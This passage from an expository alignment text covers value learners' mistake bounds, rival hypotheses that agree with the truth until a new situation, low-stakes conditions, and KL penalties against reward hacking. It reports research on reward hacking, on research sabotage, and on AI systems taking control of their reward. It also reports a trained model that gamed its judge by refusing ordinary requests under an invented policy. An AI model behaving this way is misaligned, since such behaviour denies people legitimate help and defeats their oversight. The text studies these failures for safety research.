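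*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds* shows why with the example of a sequence of $l$ zeros followed by ones forever. The change could come at any $l$, and the mixture's probabilities for all these possibilities can't add up to more than 1. After $l$ zeros, it therefore gives the change a probability of at most $2^{-K(l)}$, up to a constant factor. Most numbers near a million take at least about 20 bits to describe, so the probability is around one in a million. The learner can therefore predict a million zeros correctly and be almost certain of another when the sequence changes to ones.

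### Learning from a mistake requires surviving it

The halving argument assumes that another round follows every mistake. If a mistake destroys the learner or the people it serves, the feedback comes too late to help. Hutter's loss bounds rule out this case by assuming that the learner's actions don't affect what happens next. In his example, someone chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses, and neither choice changes the weather.

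Without that assumption, even an ideal learner may have no way to avoid a large loss. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". Suppose that an agent earns half a point per round if it stays where it is. An untried action leads permanently to one point per round in one possible world and to zero in the other. The agent can find out which world it is in only by taking that action, which it cannot undo. If it does so after $s$ of $T$ rounds, it loses $s/2$ points in the good world by having waited, and $(T-s)/2$ points in the bad world. The two losses add up to $T/2$, so whatever the agent does, it loses at least $T/4$ points in at least one of the worlds.

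Most theoretical work leaves this case out. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that most known methods with guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make a similar criticism in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, then study learners that can ask for help.

Another way around the problem is to judge an agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how little this standard requires. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that is still attainable. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets the standard, since no policy could do better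 from there.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with probability 1, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. They call an agent incapacitated if it no longer gets any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean a huge loss of options. The proof assumes that the environment offers no way to earn near-maximal rewards forever. An agent that has to become optimal everywhere can never stop trying things. If a dangerous option keeps coming up and each try has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 tries is less than 0.005 per cent.

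This theorem is about agents that must explore. A value learner that acts only on what it has learned from its labels doesn't have to explore, so it can avoid the result. It still needs a way to learn about catastrophes without causing them.

### A rival that agrees until something new happens

A learner may learn nothing from ordinary cases about the one where a mistake would be catastrophic. Suppose a hospital's value learner approves or refuses doses of a drug, and learns from a doctor's verdicts. The doctor would approve the standard dose for everyone except patients with a certain rare disorder, for whom it is fatal. No such patient has come in yet, so the false hypothesis "approve the standard dose for everyone" has matched the doctor's verdict in every case so far.

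As with the rater who prefers long answers, data that two hypotheses predict equally well don't change the ratio of their weights, so it stays at its prior value no matter how many patients the learner sees. Under a universal prior, a hypothesis that is 20 bits shorter than another has about a million times its weight. In the hospital, the rival is shorter than the truth because the truth has to describe the exception. If the difference is 20 bits, the learner is almost certain that the dose is acceptable when the first patient with the disorder arrives. It would refuse only if it treated a wrongly approved dose as about a million times worse than a wrongly refused one. As soon as the doctor corrects it, the truth outweighs the rival. This adds one mistake and about 14 to the log loss, well within the bound.

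Longer rivals are less worrying, even though there can be many of them. If the truth has no exceptions, up to about a million rivals can each add a needless exception in 20 bits, and together they could have about as much weight as the truth. But their exceptions are for different situations, so most of them still give the right answer in any particular new situation.

A harmful hypothesis may be shorter than the true one, or only slightly longer. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a research outline that concentrates on hypotheses that pursue goals of their own, gives a reason for each possibility. First, a good prior justifies the belief that one of the shortest hypotheses that fit the data is right, but the very shortest may still be wrong. Second, it may be possible to make any harmless hypothesis harmful by adding a short piece of code. Nobody has established how short that addition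 could be. A 20-bit difference in length would be reassuring for one decision, but much less so for a system that meets a million kinds of new situation.

### Are high-stakes decisions also unfamiliar ones?

So far the argument shows only that errors can fall on the worst decisions, not that they will. Suppose that 100 of a million decisions are high-stakes and scattered at random among the others. A learner with 69.3 expected errors then makes about 0.007 high-stakes errors on average, so the chance of even one is below 1 per cent. In that case, the average is a good reason for confidence. But if the 100 decisions are the first of their kind, most of the errors could fall on them.

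According to the *Prospectus*, rare prediction errors do little damage if they are random, but they can be catastrophic if something selects when they occur. A prior can therefore be nearly ideal for prediction and still be unsafe for making decisions. Errors can fall on important decisions because of deliberate sabotage, or more simply because those decisions differ from the ones the learner has already seen.

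In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones, which would let an AI system cause a catastrophe if it chose to. Developers can train and test the system on safe inputs. They can't check how it behaves on dangerous ones without risking a catastrophe, so the data lacks the high-stakes cases. If the system then takes control from people, they don't get to try again. Carlsmith calls this challenge "generalization without room for mistakes".

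As systems become more capable, inputs that were safe for testing their predecessors stop being safe. A system that is very good at manipulating people might be dangerous to talk to at all, and one that is very good at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computers. Other situations can't be tested because they haven't happened yet. For example, nobody can yet observe how a system behaves in a world where someone has really cured cancer. Success on the first set of dangerous inputs is useful evidence, but the system also has to succeed the first time on each new set.

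Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the task hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. And a system only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it receives, not on every imaginable one.

Bob's record fits "Bob is harmless" and "Bob is harmless until he gets the chance" equally well, so the record alone can't justify Carlsmith's confidence in him. That confidence has to come from what Carlsmith knows about friends and people in general, which gives the second hypothesis a very low prior weight. Developers know much less about which hypotheses a trained network favours. Carlsmith points out that they can learn more by testing a system on an enormous range of safe inputs and studying how it handles moves from one kind of safe situation to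 another. Such tests are informative to the extent that the move to dangerous inputs resembles the moves tested.

A value learner also has the advantage that a mentor can judge a catastrophe from a description. The doctor can answer a question about a patient with the rare disorder before such a patient arrives, and a single answer eliminates the rival hypothesis. But somebody has to think of the question, or the learner has to find it by searching for cases where its hypotheses disagree. A correct verdict on a description also doesn't guarantee that the system will act on that verdict when the situation is real.

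### When is a bound on total error enough?

In 2021, Christiano proposed low stakes as a condition under which this problem does not arise. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions makes much difference, so people need to care only about average behaviour over long periods. The learner may do badly when something new comes up, but people can correct it before the damage becomes serious.

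*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates the condition using $\rho$, the most that any single decision can change the expected total value, and $k$, the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. The stakes are low if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything that could be lost.

The halving argument shows why both quantities matter. Suppose the learner makes $k$ decisions at a time and receives the labels only at the end of each batch. Within a batch, it may make the same mistake $k$ times. The labels from any batch containing a mistake remove at least half of the remaining weight, so at most $K$ batches can contain mistakes. The learner therefore makes at most $kK$ mistakes and loses at most $\rho k K$. With $K = 100$, batches of 1,000 and at most one dollar at stake per decision, it loses at most 100,000 dollars,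 however long it runs. If one decision could bankrupt the company, $\rho$ is the value of the company, and the bound is too large to be useful.

For this to work, $\rho$ has to include a decision's later consequences. Christiano measures the value of a decision by what would follow if the system behaved well from then on. One can then start from a history in which every decision is good and replace the decisions one at a time with those the system actually made. Each replacement lowers the value by at most $\rho$, and the last one produces the actual history, so the individual losses add up to the total loss even if early decisions affect later ones.

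Christiano's own bound comes from the theory of online learning and is of order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ decisions. For a million decisions with $k = 1$, the bound is about $1{,}000\rho$, or a thousandth of $\rho$ per decision. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for convex problems, in which a learner can't get stuck in a poor solution. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks, but he has no proof.

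The bound also requires the training signal to be correct. If training leaves the system wrong in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, Buhl and colleagues add a term of order $\rho\varepsilon T$, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 100 million decisions, this term is $100{,}000\rho$, ten times $\rho\sqrt{T}$. Low stakes therefore rule out sudden disasters but not slow ones. Christiano accepts that things could deteriorate in thousands of small steps if people don't understand what their AI systems are doing.

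Buhl and colleagues try to design a low-stakes setting for a system that does AI research inside a company. The system works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then sends back a paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. They argue that sabotaging the research would take at least $Z$ bad actions in a single run, and that the system's error rate is too low to produce that many.

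The strength of this argument depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, sabotage takes 50 bad actions and the error rate is 0.1 per cent, so the expected number of bad actions is ten. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more is below one in $10^{18}$. If only the average is known, the chance could be as high as 20 per cent, because one run in five could contain 50 errors and the others none. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and note that errors could accumulate if separate runs coordinate. They also warn that further training could give the system more harmful options, which would lower $Z$.

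They expect that the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. A few errors would then be enough to cause a disaster, and retraining afterwards would no longer protect anyone. They do suggest that people may make fewer errors when the consequences would be more severe, so that the remaining errors are inconsequential. This is plausible for cases somebody has examined carefully, since people usually take more care when more is at stake, but it offers little protection in cases nobody recognised as serious.

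### Good on average and bad at one task

Everything above applies to a learner that computes the mixture exactly. A trained network only approximates it, and the October 2026 result by Li and Teng, described earlier, shows that approximation can preserve average performance while badly degrading performance on individual tasks. For any nonzero excess log loss $\eta$, however small, there are infinitely many environments in which the extra error can reach the order of $\eta\,2^K$.

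In the hospital example, an exact mixture that is wrong about a new kind of patient corrects itself as soon as it sees the right verdict, but the approximate predictor in Li and Teng's construction keeps guessing at random for a long stretch after its data have made the right answer clear. This failure would barely change its average score on a benchmark of many tasks.

Li and Teng also derive a bound for a whole family of tasks. If the family has a share $s$ of the training weight, the average extra error on it is at most of order

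$$\log_2\frac{1}{s} + \frac{\eta}{s}.$$

For $\eta = 0.01$ and a family with a millionth of the weight, this is about 10,020, ignoring constant factors. If the developers raise the family's share to 1 per cent and train the predictor to the same accuracy, the figure falls to about 8. The other tasks are affected little, because they keep 99 per cent of the weight. Adding examples of rare but important situations is therefore an effective remedy, provided the developers know which situations to add.

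Finite training data make omissions worse. Li and Teng point out that a predictor may give probability zero to a possible event that never appeared in its training sequences. Its expected log loss can then be infinite, however many sequences the developers use. Its average squared error can still be small, because a rare event adds little to the average even when the predictor fails on it completely.

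## What happens when an optimiser acts on the learner's predictions?

So far, the learner's hard cases have arisen regardless of its predictions, as when a patient with a rare disorder turns up at a hospital. An optimiser searches through possible actions and takes the one with the best predicted result, so it also influences which situations arise. If the learner overrates an action, the optimiser is especially likely to choose it.

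Suppose a learner rates 9,990 of 10,000 plans correctly but rates the other ten, which are harmful, above all the rest. Its error rate on randomly chosen plans is one in a thousand, but an agent that always takes the top-rated plan will take a harmful one every time.

Small random errors have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a thousand plans are equally good, and the learner's ratings contain errors with a standard deviation of one point. The errors average zero over all the plans, but the learner overrates the plan it rates highest by about 3.2 points on average, or by 4.9 if there are a million plans. A learner that has often seen its high ratings turn out too high can correct for this. As Abram Demski notes in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, that doesn't help with extreme options, which the learner has rarely encountered. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one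 when people optimise for it.) The *AISC team report* adds that the designers usually have little data about the true value of the actions that look best. The agent then has to rely on its prior.

### Eight candidate objectives

Suppose a value learner has eight candidate objectives, each with weight 1/8, and one of them is right. Each objective rates every plan, and doing nothing rates 0. A plan's score is the highest number x such that objectives with at least half of the weight rate the plan x or higher. The agent takes the plan with the highest score. A choice is bad if the right objective rates it below 0. The mentor reports every bad choice, and the learner removes every objective that rated it above 0.

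The agent acts only on plans with a positive score, so each report removes at least half of the remaining weight. As in the halving argument, the agent can make at most three bad choices.

Suppose one plan gets a 6 from all eight objectives, and another gets a 9 from the seven wrong objectives and minus a million from the right one. Their scores are 6 and 9, so the agent takes the second plan. The mentor's report then removes all seven wrong objectives, and the agent never makes another bad choice. It has made only one of the three bad choices the bound allows, but the argument doesn't limit how bad that choice can be.

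Averaging the ratings would have prevented this disaster, because the average includes the rating of minus a million. But the right objective still has only an eighth of the weight, so the agent will accept a loss of almost seven points on it in return for one extra point on each of the others. Demski calculates, assuming that all the objectives use the same limited scale, that the right objective needs more than half of the weight to be guaranteed any influence on the agent's choices.

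The limit of three bad choices also fails when the agent averages the objectives' ratings. If one wrong objective rates a plan at 10 and the other seven rate it at −1, the average is positive and the agent takes the plan. Feedback that the plan was bad then removes only one objective, so up to seven bad choices are possible.

Demski expects real cases to be better than the worst case, because objectives that fit the same data tend to agree about a lot. It may be hard to find a plan that satisfies seven of them and ruins the eighth. Nobody has shown how much agreement would be enough, and a more thorough search is more likely to find such a plan.

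The limit of three also depends on the mentor's reports:

| What the mentor reports | Bad choices by the agent that needs half the weight |
|---|---|
| Every bad choice | at most 3 |
| Each bad choice with a 10 per cent chance, and the learner ignores silence | at most 30 on average |
| Nothing about some kinds of harm, and the learner ignores silence | no limit |
| Nothing about some kinds of harm, and the learner takes silence as approval | no limit, and the learner may discard the right objective |

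In the third row, the agent can repeat a bad choice forever if nobody reports it, as with any mistake that the mentor overlooks. Reports gradually rule out the harmful plans that people notice, leaving the ones they miss. In the last row, the learner treats the lack of a report as evidence against any objective under which the plan is bad, including the right one.

### Tying the optimiser to familiar behaviour

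Developers can limit the damage by keeping the optimiser close to behaviour they already trust. In reinforcement learning, they train a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to earn a high reward. For a language model, they usually start with a base policy that imitates what people write, and the reward often comes from a learned model of human ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the trained policy may exploit errors in the reward model, so developers typically subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy. With $\pi$ for the trained policy and $\xi$ for the base policy, training maximises

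$$\text{average reward} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi).$$

The average in the KL divergence is taken over the trained policy's actions. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty discourages unusual behaviour but does not rule it out. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the best policy under this objective multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the base policy gives an answer a probability of one in a million, and its reward is one point higher than that of every other answer. The best policy chooses that answer about 2 per cent of the time when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 99.8 per cent of the time when $\lambda = 0.05$.

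Developers can also set a fixed KL budget. Making an action certain when its base probability is $q$ uses $\ln(1/q)$ nats. Ten nats are enough to do this for an action with a base probability of one in 22,000, and twenty are enough for one in 485 million.

### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. When developers train an imitator $\xi$ on the actions of a trusted policy $\tau$, they make $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\xi)$ small. Solomonoff's theorem also limits the divergence in this direction. Keeping this divergence small ensures that the imitator gives enough probability to the actions the trusted policy takes. But the divergence rises only slightly if the imitator also gives a little probability to actions the trusted policy would never take.

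For safety, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ has to be small, because it is large when the optimised policy $\pi$ does things the trusted policy $\tau$ wouldn't. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-outcome example in which this divergence is infinite even though both policies are very close to the imitator.

Suppose the only actions are a safe one and a disastrous one, and the trusted policy $\tau$ never takes the disastrous one. If an imitator $\xi$ gives the disastrous action a probability of 0.005, then $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\xi)$ is about 0.005 nats. If the optimised policy $\pi$ is identical to the imitator, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)$ is zero. Yet $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ is infinite, because $\pi$ sometimes takes the disastrous action and $\tau$ never does.

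An optimiser can make this much worse. If the disastrous action earns the highest reward, a budget of 0.01 nats lets the optimised policy take it 1.8 per cent of the time, and a budget of 5.3 nats lets it take that action every time. If the base policy were the trusted policy, no finite budget would let the optimised policy take it.

An imitator acting alone would take the disastrous action as often as it predicts that action, once in 200 times. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Their position is consistent with the 2024 paper, in which the danger comes from an optimiser that seeks out the imitator's small errors.

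Other measures can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.01, the optimiser could give the disastrous action a probability of 1 per cent, even if the base policy were perfect. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions that maximise expected reward become more likely.

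### How much does a near-optimal policy cost?

Their main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator with a universal prior, which has watched trusted people act and then serves as the base policy. The agent has a utility function $U$, such as the sum of its rewards. Let $E$ be an event that happens for the first time after some history $h$, and let $v$ be any value below the best that the agent could expect from then on. Theorem 1 states that some policy $\pi$ has an expected value above $v$ and satisfies

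$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \;<\; K(U) + K(E) + K\bigl(v\,\xi(h)\bigr) + d \quad \text{bits}.$$

After something new happens, a near-optimal policy incurs a penalty no larger than the description lengths of the utility function, the event and a number that determines when the search for a good policy stops, plus a constant $d$. That number is $v$ times the probability the mixture gave to the history, and $d$ covers some fixed pieces of code. Neither the amount of training data nor what the trusted people did appears in the bound.

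The proof uses rivals that agree with the truth until a new situation, as in the hospital example. Write $\Delta$ for the right-hand side.

1. Take any hypothesis about how the trusted people act. Build a second one that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, then predicts that they will follow the near-optimal policy $\pi$. Its program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.
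2. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
3. Doing this for every hypothesis shows that at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight predicts $\pi$ after $E$. The imitator therefore gives any series of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it, and the logarithm of the ratio is at most $\Delta$ bits.

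If $\Delta$ is 60 bits, for example, the policy uses at most 42 nats over the agent's remaining life. That averages 0.00004 nats per action over a million actions, so a per-action limit that looks very strict may still allow the policy. The agent can also save its budget by imitating people until something new happens, if it loses little by waiting.

A lifetime budget of 20 nats (29 bits) would be too small for a 60-bit policy, so the theorem wouldn't apply. A budget that small would also leave little room for useful departures from human behaviour.

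Cohen and colleagues assume that the utility function is imperfect and that the surest way to get nearly the maximum reward is to take control of the reward from people. The theorem doesn't show that the near-optimal policy is harmful, and if the optimum is harmless, an easy route to it does no damage.

### Do new events run out?

More experience makes simple new events rarer, but this may not make the KL limit much more effective, because reaching a particular time step is itself a new event. Describing step number $T$ takes at most about $\log_2 T$ bits plus a smaller overhead. The $\log_2 T$ term is about 20 bits for step one million and 40 for step one trillion, so a million times as much experience adds only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to the KL divergence needed to use the current step as the event.

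Some later steps are much easier to describe. For example, $10^{100}$ has a far shorter description than most numbers of its size. According to Proposition 2 in the 2024 paper, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, it eventually grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. But the simplest event may come long after the agent has stopped running, so the logarithmic estimate is more relevant to an agent that runs for a limited time.

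Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Such events give an optimiser more opportunities than the number of steps alone.

### A teacher that says nothing

They also tested part of the argument on a language model. The base policy was Mixtral, an open-weight model close to the state of the art at the time. The agent played a teacher by adding text to a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 according to how positive the reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

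The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but either a high-reward strategy outweighed the penalty or the penalty stopped the agent from learning anything. They then designed the policy to stay within a total KL budget for each conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

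With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish this pattern, and continuing it used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing, which increased its reward by fitting more empty replies into each conversation. With 10 nats, the agent pursued the same strategy with only moderate success.

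The language model GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Which was better? | Which was more complex or unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget halved the average KL divergence per token. Yet the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend thinking about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

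They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agent stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates human behaviour but was more than 10 nats away from human behaviour itself. Their guess is plausible, but they had no direct measure of how often people do this.

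The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies in general have short descriptions, because silence would have been simple whether or not it was optimal. The optimiser also produced only an unhelpful teacher, which is bad but not catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to show the much worse failure in which an agent takes control of its own reward.

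The theorem is also limited because no real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. A trained network might give far more or far less weight than the ideal imitator does to "people act normally until $E$, then maximise reward". Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal version of very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful. That is a reason to test for the problem, but it doesn't give a number of nats for any particular network.

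### Later tests of the KL penalty

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty on a related problem. The researchers trained small models to copy the scores of a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used these small judges to reward other language models during training. One small judge agreed closely with the stronger one on a fixed test set, scoring 0.88 where 1 is perfect agreement. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on that small judge's rewards, the stronger judge's scores for the model eventually fell while the small judge's rose. They saw similar behaviour with all four KL penalty weights they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

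When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the stronger judge's scores rose too, which seemed to solve the problem. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy forbidding them and praise its own refusal. Asked for an essay on good habits, it replied that the rules prohibited writing text. The stronger judge gave such answers high marks even after the researchers changed its instructions to target the trick. On a public benchmark with a different judge, the same model beat a baseline in about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons.

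These results confirm that an optimiser can exploit a predictor that is accurate on ordinary data, and that a moderate KL penalty may not stop it. They don't test Theorem 1 itself, because there was no trusted policy to compare the trained models with.

A penalty may work better when large errors in the reward are sufficiently rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning their probability falls quickly with size, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy achieve arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy. Suppose an error gives a useless answer a reward of a million, and the base policy gives that answer one time in a billion. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds 1,000 to the average reward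 but only 0.013 nats to the KL divergence from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues report that the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but warn that future sources of reward may not be.

A KL limit also holds only for the kind of prompts developers use to compute the penalty. If every training prompt includes safety instructions, the limit guarantees nothing about conversations without them. For prompts like those in training, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that an average divergence of $\kappa$ nats can change the share of unsafe answers by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. That is 10 percentage points for 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats or more the bound reaches 100 points and rules nothing out.

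A stronger penalty also suppresses good behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. It also cancelled a reduction in cheating that training otherwise achieved, because it pulled the model back towards the base model's mix of honest and dishonest solutions. *CARE-RFT* (2026) likewise found smaller gains in mathematics with a KL penalty than without one, though the penalty helped to preserve factual accuracy.

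Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used KL regularisation, but that can no longer be assumed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training methods from 2025 that work without an explicit penalty. It argues that improving the reward is more direct, since a penalised optimiser still optimises the wrong objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards solutions where small changes to the network have little effect and the reward model tends to be more accurate. This did better than a KL penalty in several language-model experiments. Cohen and colleagues would keep the penalty but replace the base policy with a cautious imitator that asks for help when unsure.

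## How many questions must a learner ask to make no mistakes at all?

The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues recommend asks for help when it is unsure, so how many questions it asks depends on how sure it must be before it acts. If no mistake is acceptable, it must ask whenever its surviving hypotheses disagree, because any of them could be true.

Avoiding all mistakes can take far more feedback than learning from them. If the truth has prior weight $w$, a halving learner makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes, but a learner that must never err can need about $1/w$ questions. For a weight of one in a million, that means at most 19 mistakes, compared with about a million questions. For a 100-bit rule, it means at most 100 mistakes, compared with about $10^{30}$ questions.

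### One question per hypothesis

Christiano gave a simple example in 2021, in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. There are $N$ hypotheses about the mentor, one of which is true, and $N$ decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On each decision, a different hypothesis predicts that the mentor would call a certain action catastrophic, while all the others predict that the mentor would approve it. The action is fine except on the one decision where the true hypothesis predicts catastrophe, and nobody knows in advance which decision that is.

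Here is a run with four hypotheses, in which D is true.

| Decision | Predict approval | Predict catastrophe | Mentor's answer | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D | A | approve | B, C, D |
| 2 | C, D | B | approve | C, D |
| 3 | D | C | approve | D |
| 4 | – | D | no need to ask | D |

Each answer removes one hypothesis, so the learner asks three questions. (Only the true hypothesis is left after $N-1$ answers, although Christiano says the learner has to ask about all $N$ decisions.) If B had been true, the second answer would have removed all the other remaining hypotheses at once. The learner can't count on that, but it can't skip the second question either, because it would then approve a catastrophe if B is true.

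A halving learner that sees the right answer after every decision makes at most one mistake here, but that mistake is the catastrophe. The example has the same structure as Littlestone's million rules, where a learner can learn the right rule with either one mistake or 999,999 questions.

The count also applies to hypotheses with unequal weights. At most $1/w$ hypotheses can have a weight of $w$ or more, because the weights add up to no more than 1. If the designer knows that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least $w$, the learner can discard all lighter hypotheses at the start. Each question then removes at least one of the remaining hypotheses, so the learner asks fewer than $1/w$ questions. Without a lower limit on the true hypothesis's weight, the number of questions may have no finite limit, since an infinite list can contain infinitely many light hypotheses that each disagree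 with the truth on a different case.

Cohen agreed that the number of questions can't grow more slowly than $1/w$ in Christiano's example, and added that the bound in his own paper is worse. He called the example preposterous as a picture of the real world because he expects ordinary observations to remove wrong models quickly.

### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) made this way of learning into a general framework. It was motivated by reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions affect which cases it meets next, so the framework doesn't assume that the cases come from a fixed source and allows an adversary to pick them. For each case, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", and it sees the right answer only if it says "I don't know". The run fails if any answer is wrong.

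"Knows What It Knows" gives the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With 20 regulars there are 380 ways to pick the two people, so an owner who asks whenever the pairs still possible imply different outcomes needs at most 379 questions. An owner who is willing to risk wrong guesses can keep his mistakes to at most 8. An owner who only memorised the result for each guest list might have to ask about all 1,048,576 lists.

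The gap can be much wider for other everyday rules. Suppose an action is acceptable only if certain conditions all hold, and the learner must find out which of 40 yes-or-no features matter and whether each of those must be a yes or a no. Li and colleagues note that a learner can learn such a rule with at most 41 mistakes, but one that must make no mistakes can need on the order of $2^{20}$ questions, or about a million.

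But the number of hypotheses is only an upper limit on the number of questions. A learner that may not err asks about a case exactly when some hypothesis fits all the earlier answers but is wrong on this one. For rules with definite answers, the most questions it can need is therefore the eluder dimension from the bounds on selective sampling. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that this dimension can reach its upper limit of $N-1$ even for a very simple class of $N$ hypotheses. Suppose a doctor approves every dose up to some unknown maximum, and there are a million possible maxima. A learner that chooses which doses to ask about can halve the range each time, so it needs only 20 questions. But if patients arrive in order of increasing dose and the doctor keeps approving, each new dose might be the first one too high, and the learner has to ask every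 time.

Other classes need far fewer questions than they have hypotheses. Suppose the mentor's score for an action is a weighted sum of three features. If an action with features (1, 1, 1) scores 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) scores 1, an action with (0, 1, 1) must score 2. With $d$ features, a learner needs at most $d$ exact scores to work out all the others, even though there are infinitely many possible weights.

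If the scores contain random errors and the learner has to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the best method in the 2008 paper needs on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 features and an accuracy of 0.1, that is roughly 80 million questions, compared with 20 when the scores have no errors.

### What one mistake buys

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, let the learner make a few mistakes. Allowing even one greatly reduces the number of questions it must ask. Suppose a learner has $N$ hypotheses and may make one mistake. For each case, it checks how the remaining hypotheses split. If the smaller side has at least $\sqrt N$ hypotheses, it asks. Otherwise it predicts the larger side's answer.

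1. Each answer before the mistake removes at least $\sqrt N$ hypotheses, because both sides have at least that many. There can be at most $\sqrt N$ such questions.
2. When the learner makes its mistake, the truth was on the smaller side. Fewer than $\sqrt N$ hypotheses survive.
3. From then on the learner asks whenever the survivors disagree. Each answer removes at least one, so it asks fewer than $\sqrt N$ further questions.

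The total is below $2\sqrt N$. For $N = 2^{20}$, a single permitted mistake cuts the limit from about a million questions to 2,048.

With $k$ mistakes allowed, the learner works in $k+1$ stages. At the start it asks only if the smaller side has more than $N^{k/(k+1)}$ hypotheses, and it lowers this threshold after every mistake. Each stage needs at most $N^{1/(k+1)}$ questions, so the total is at most

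$$(k+1)\,N^{1/(k+1)}.$$

If the learner is allowed three mistakes and $N = 2^{20}$, the list shrinks from $2^{20}$ to $2^{15}$, then $2^{10}$, then $2^5$ as the learner uses up its mistakes. Each of the four stages needs at most 32 questions, for a total of at most 128.

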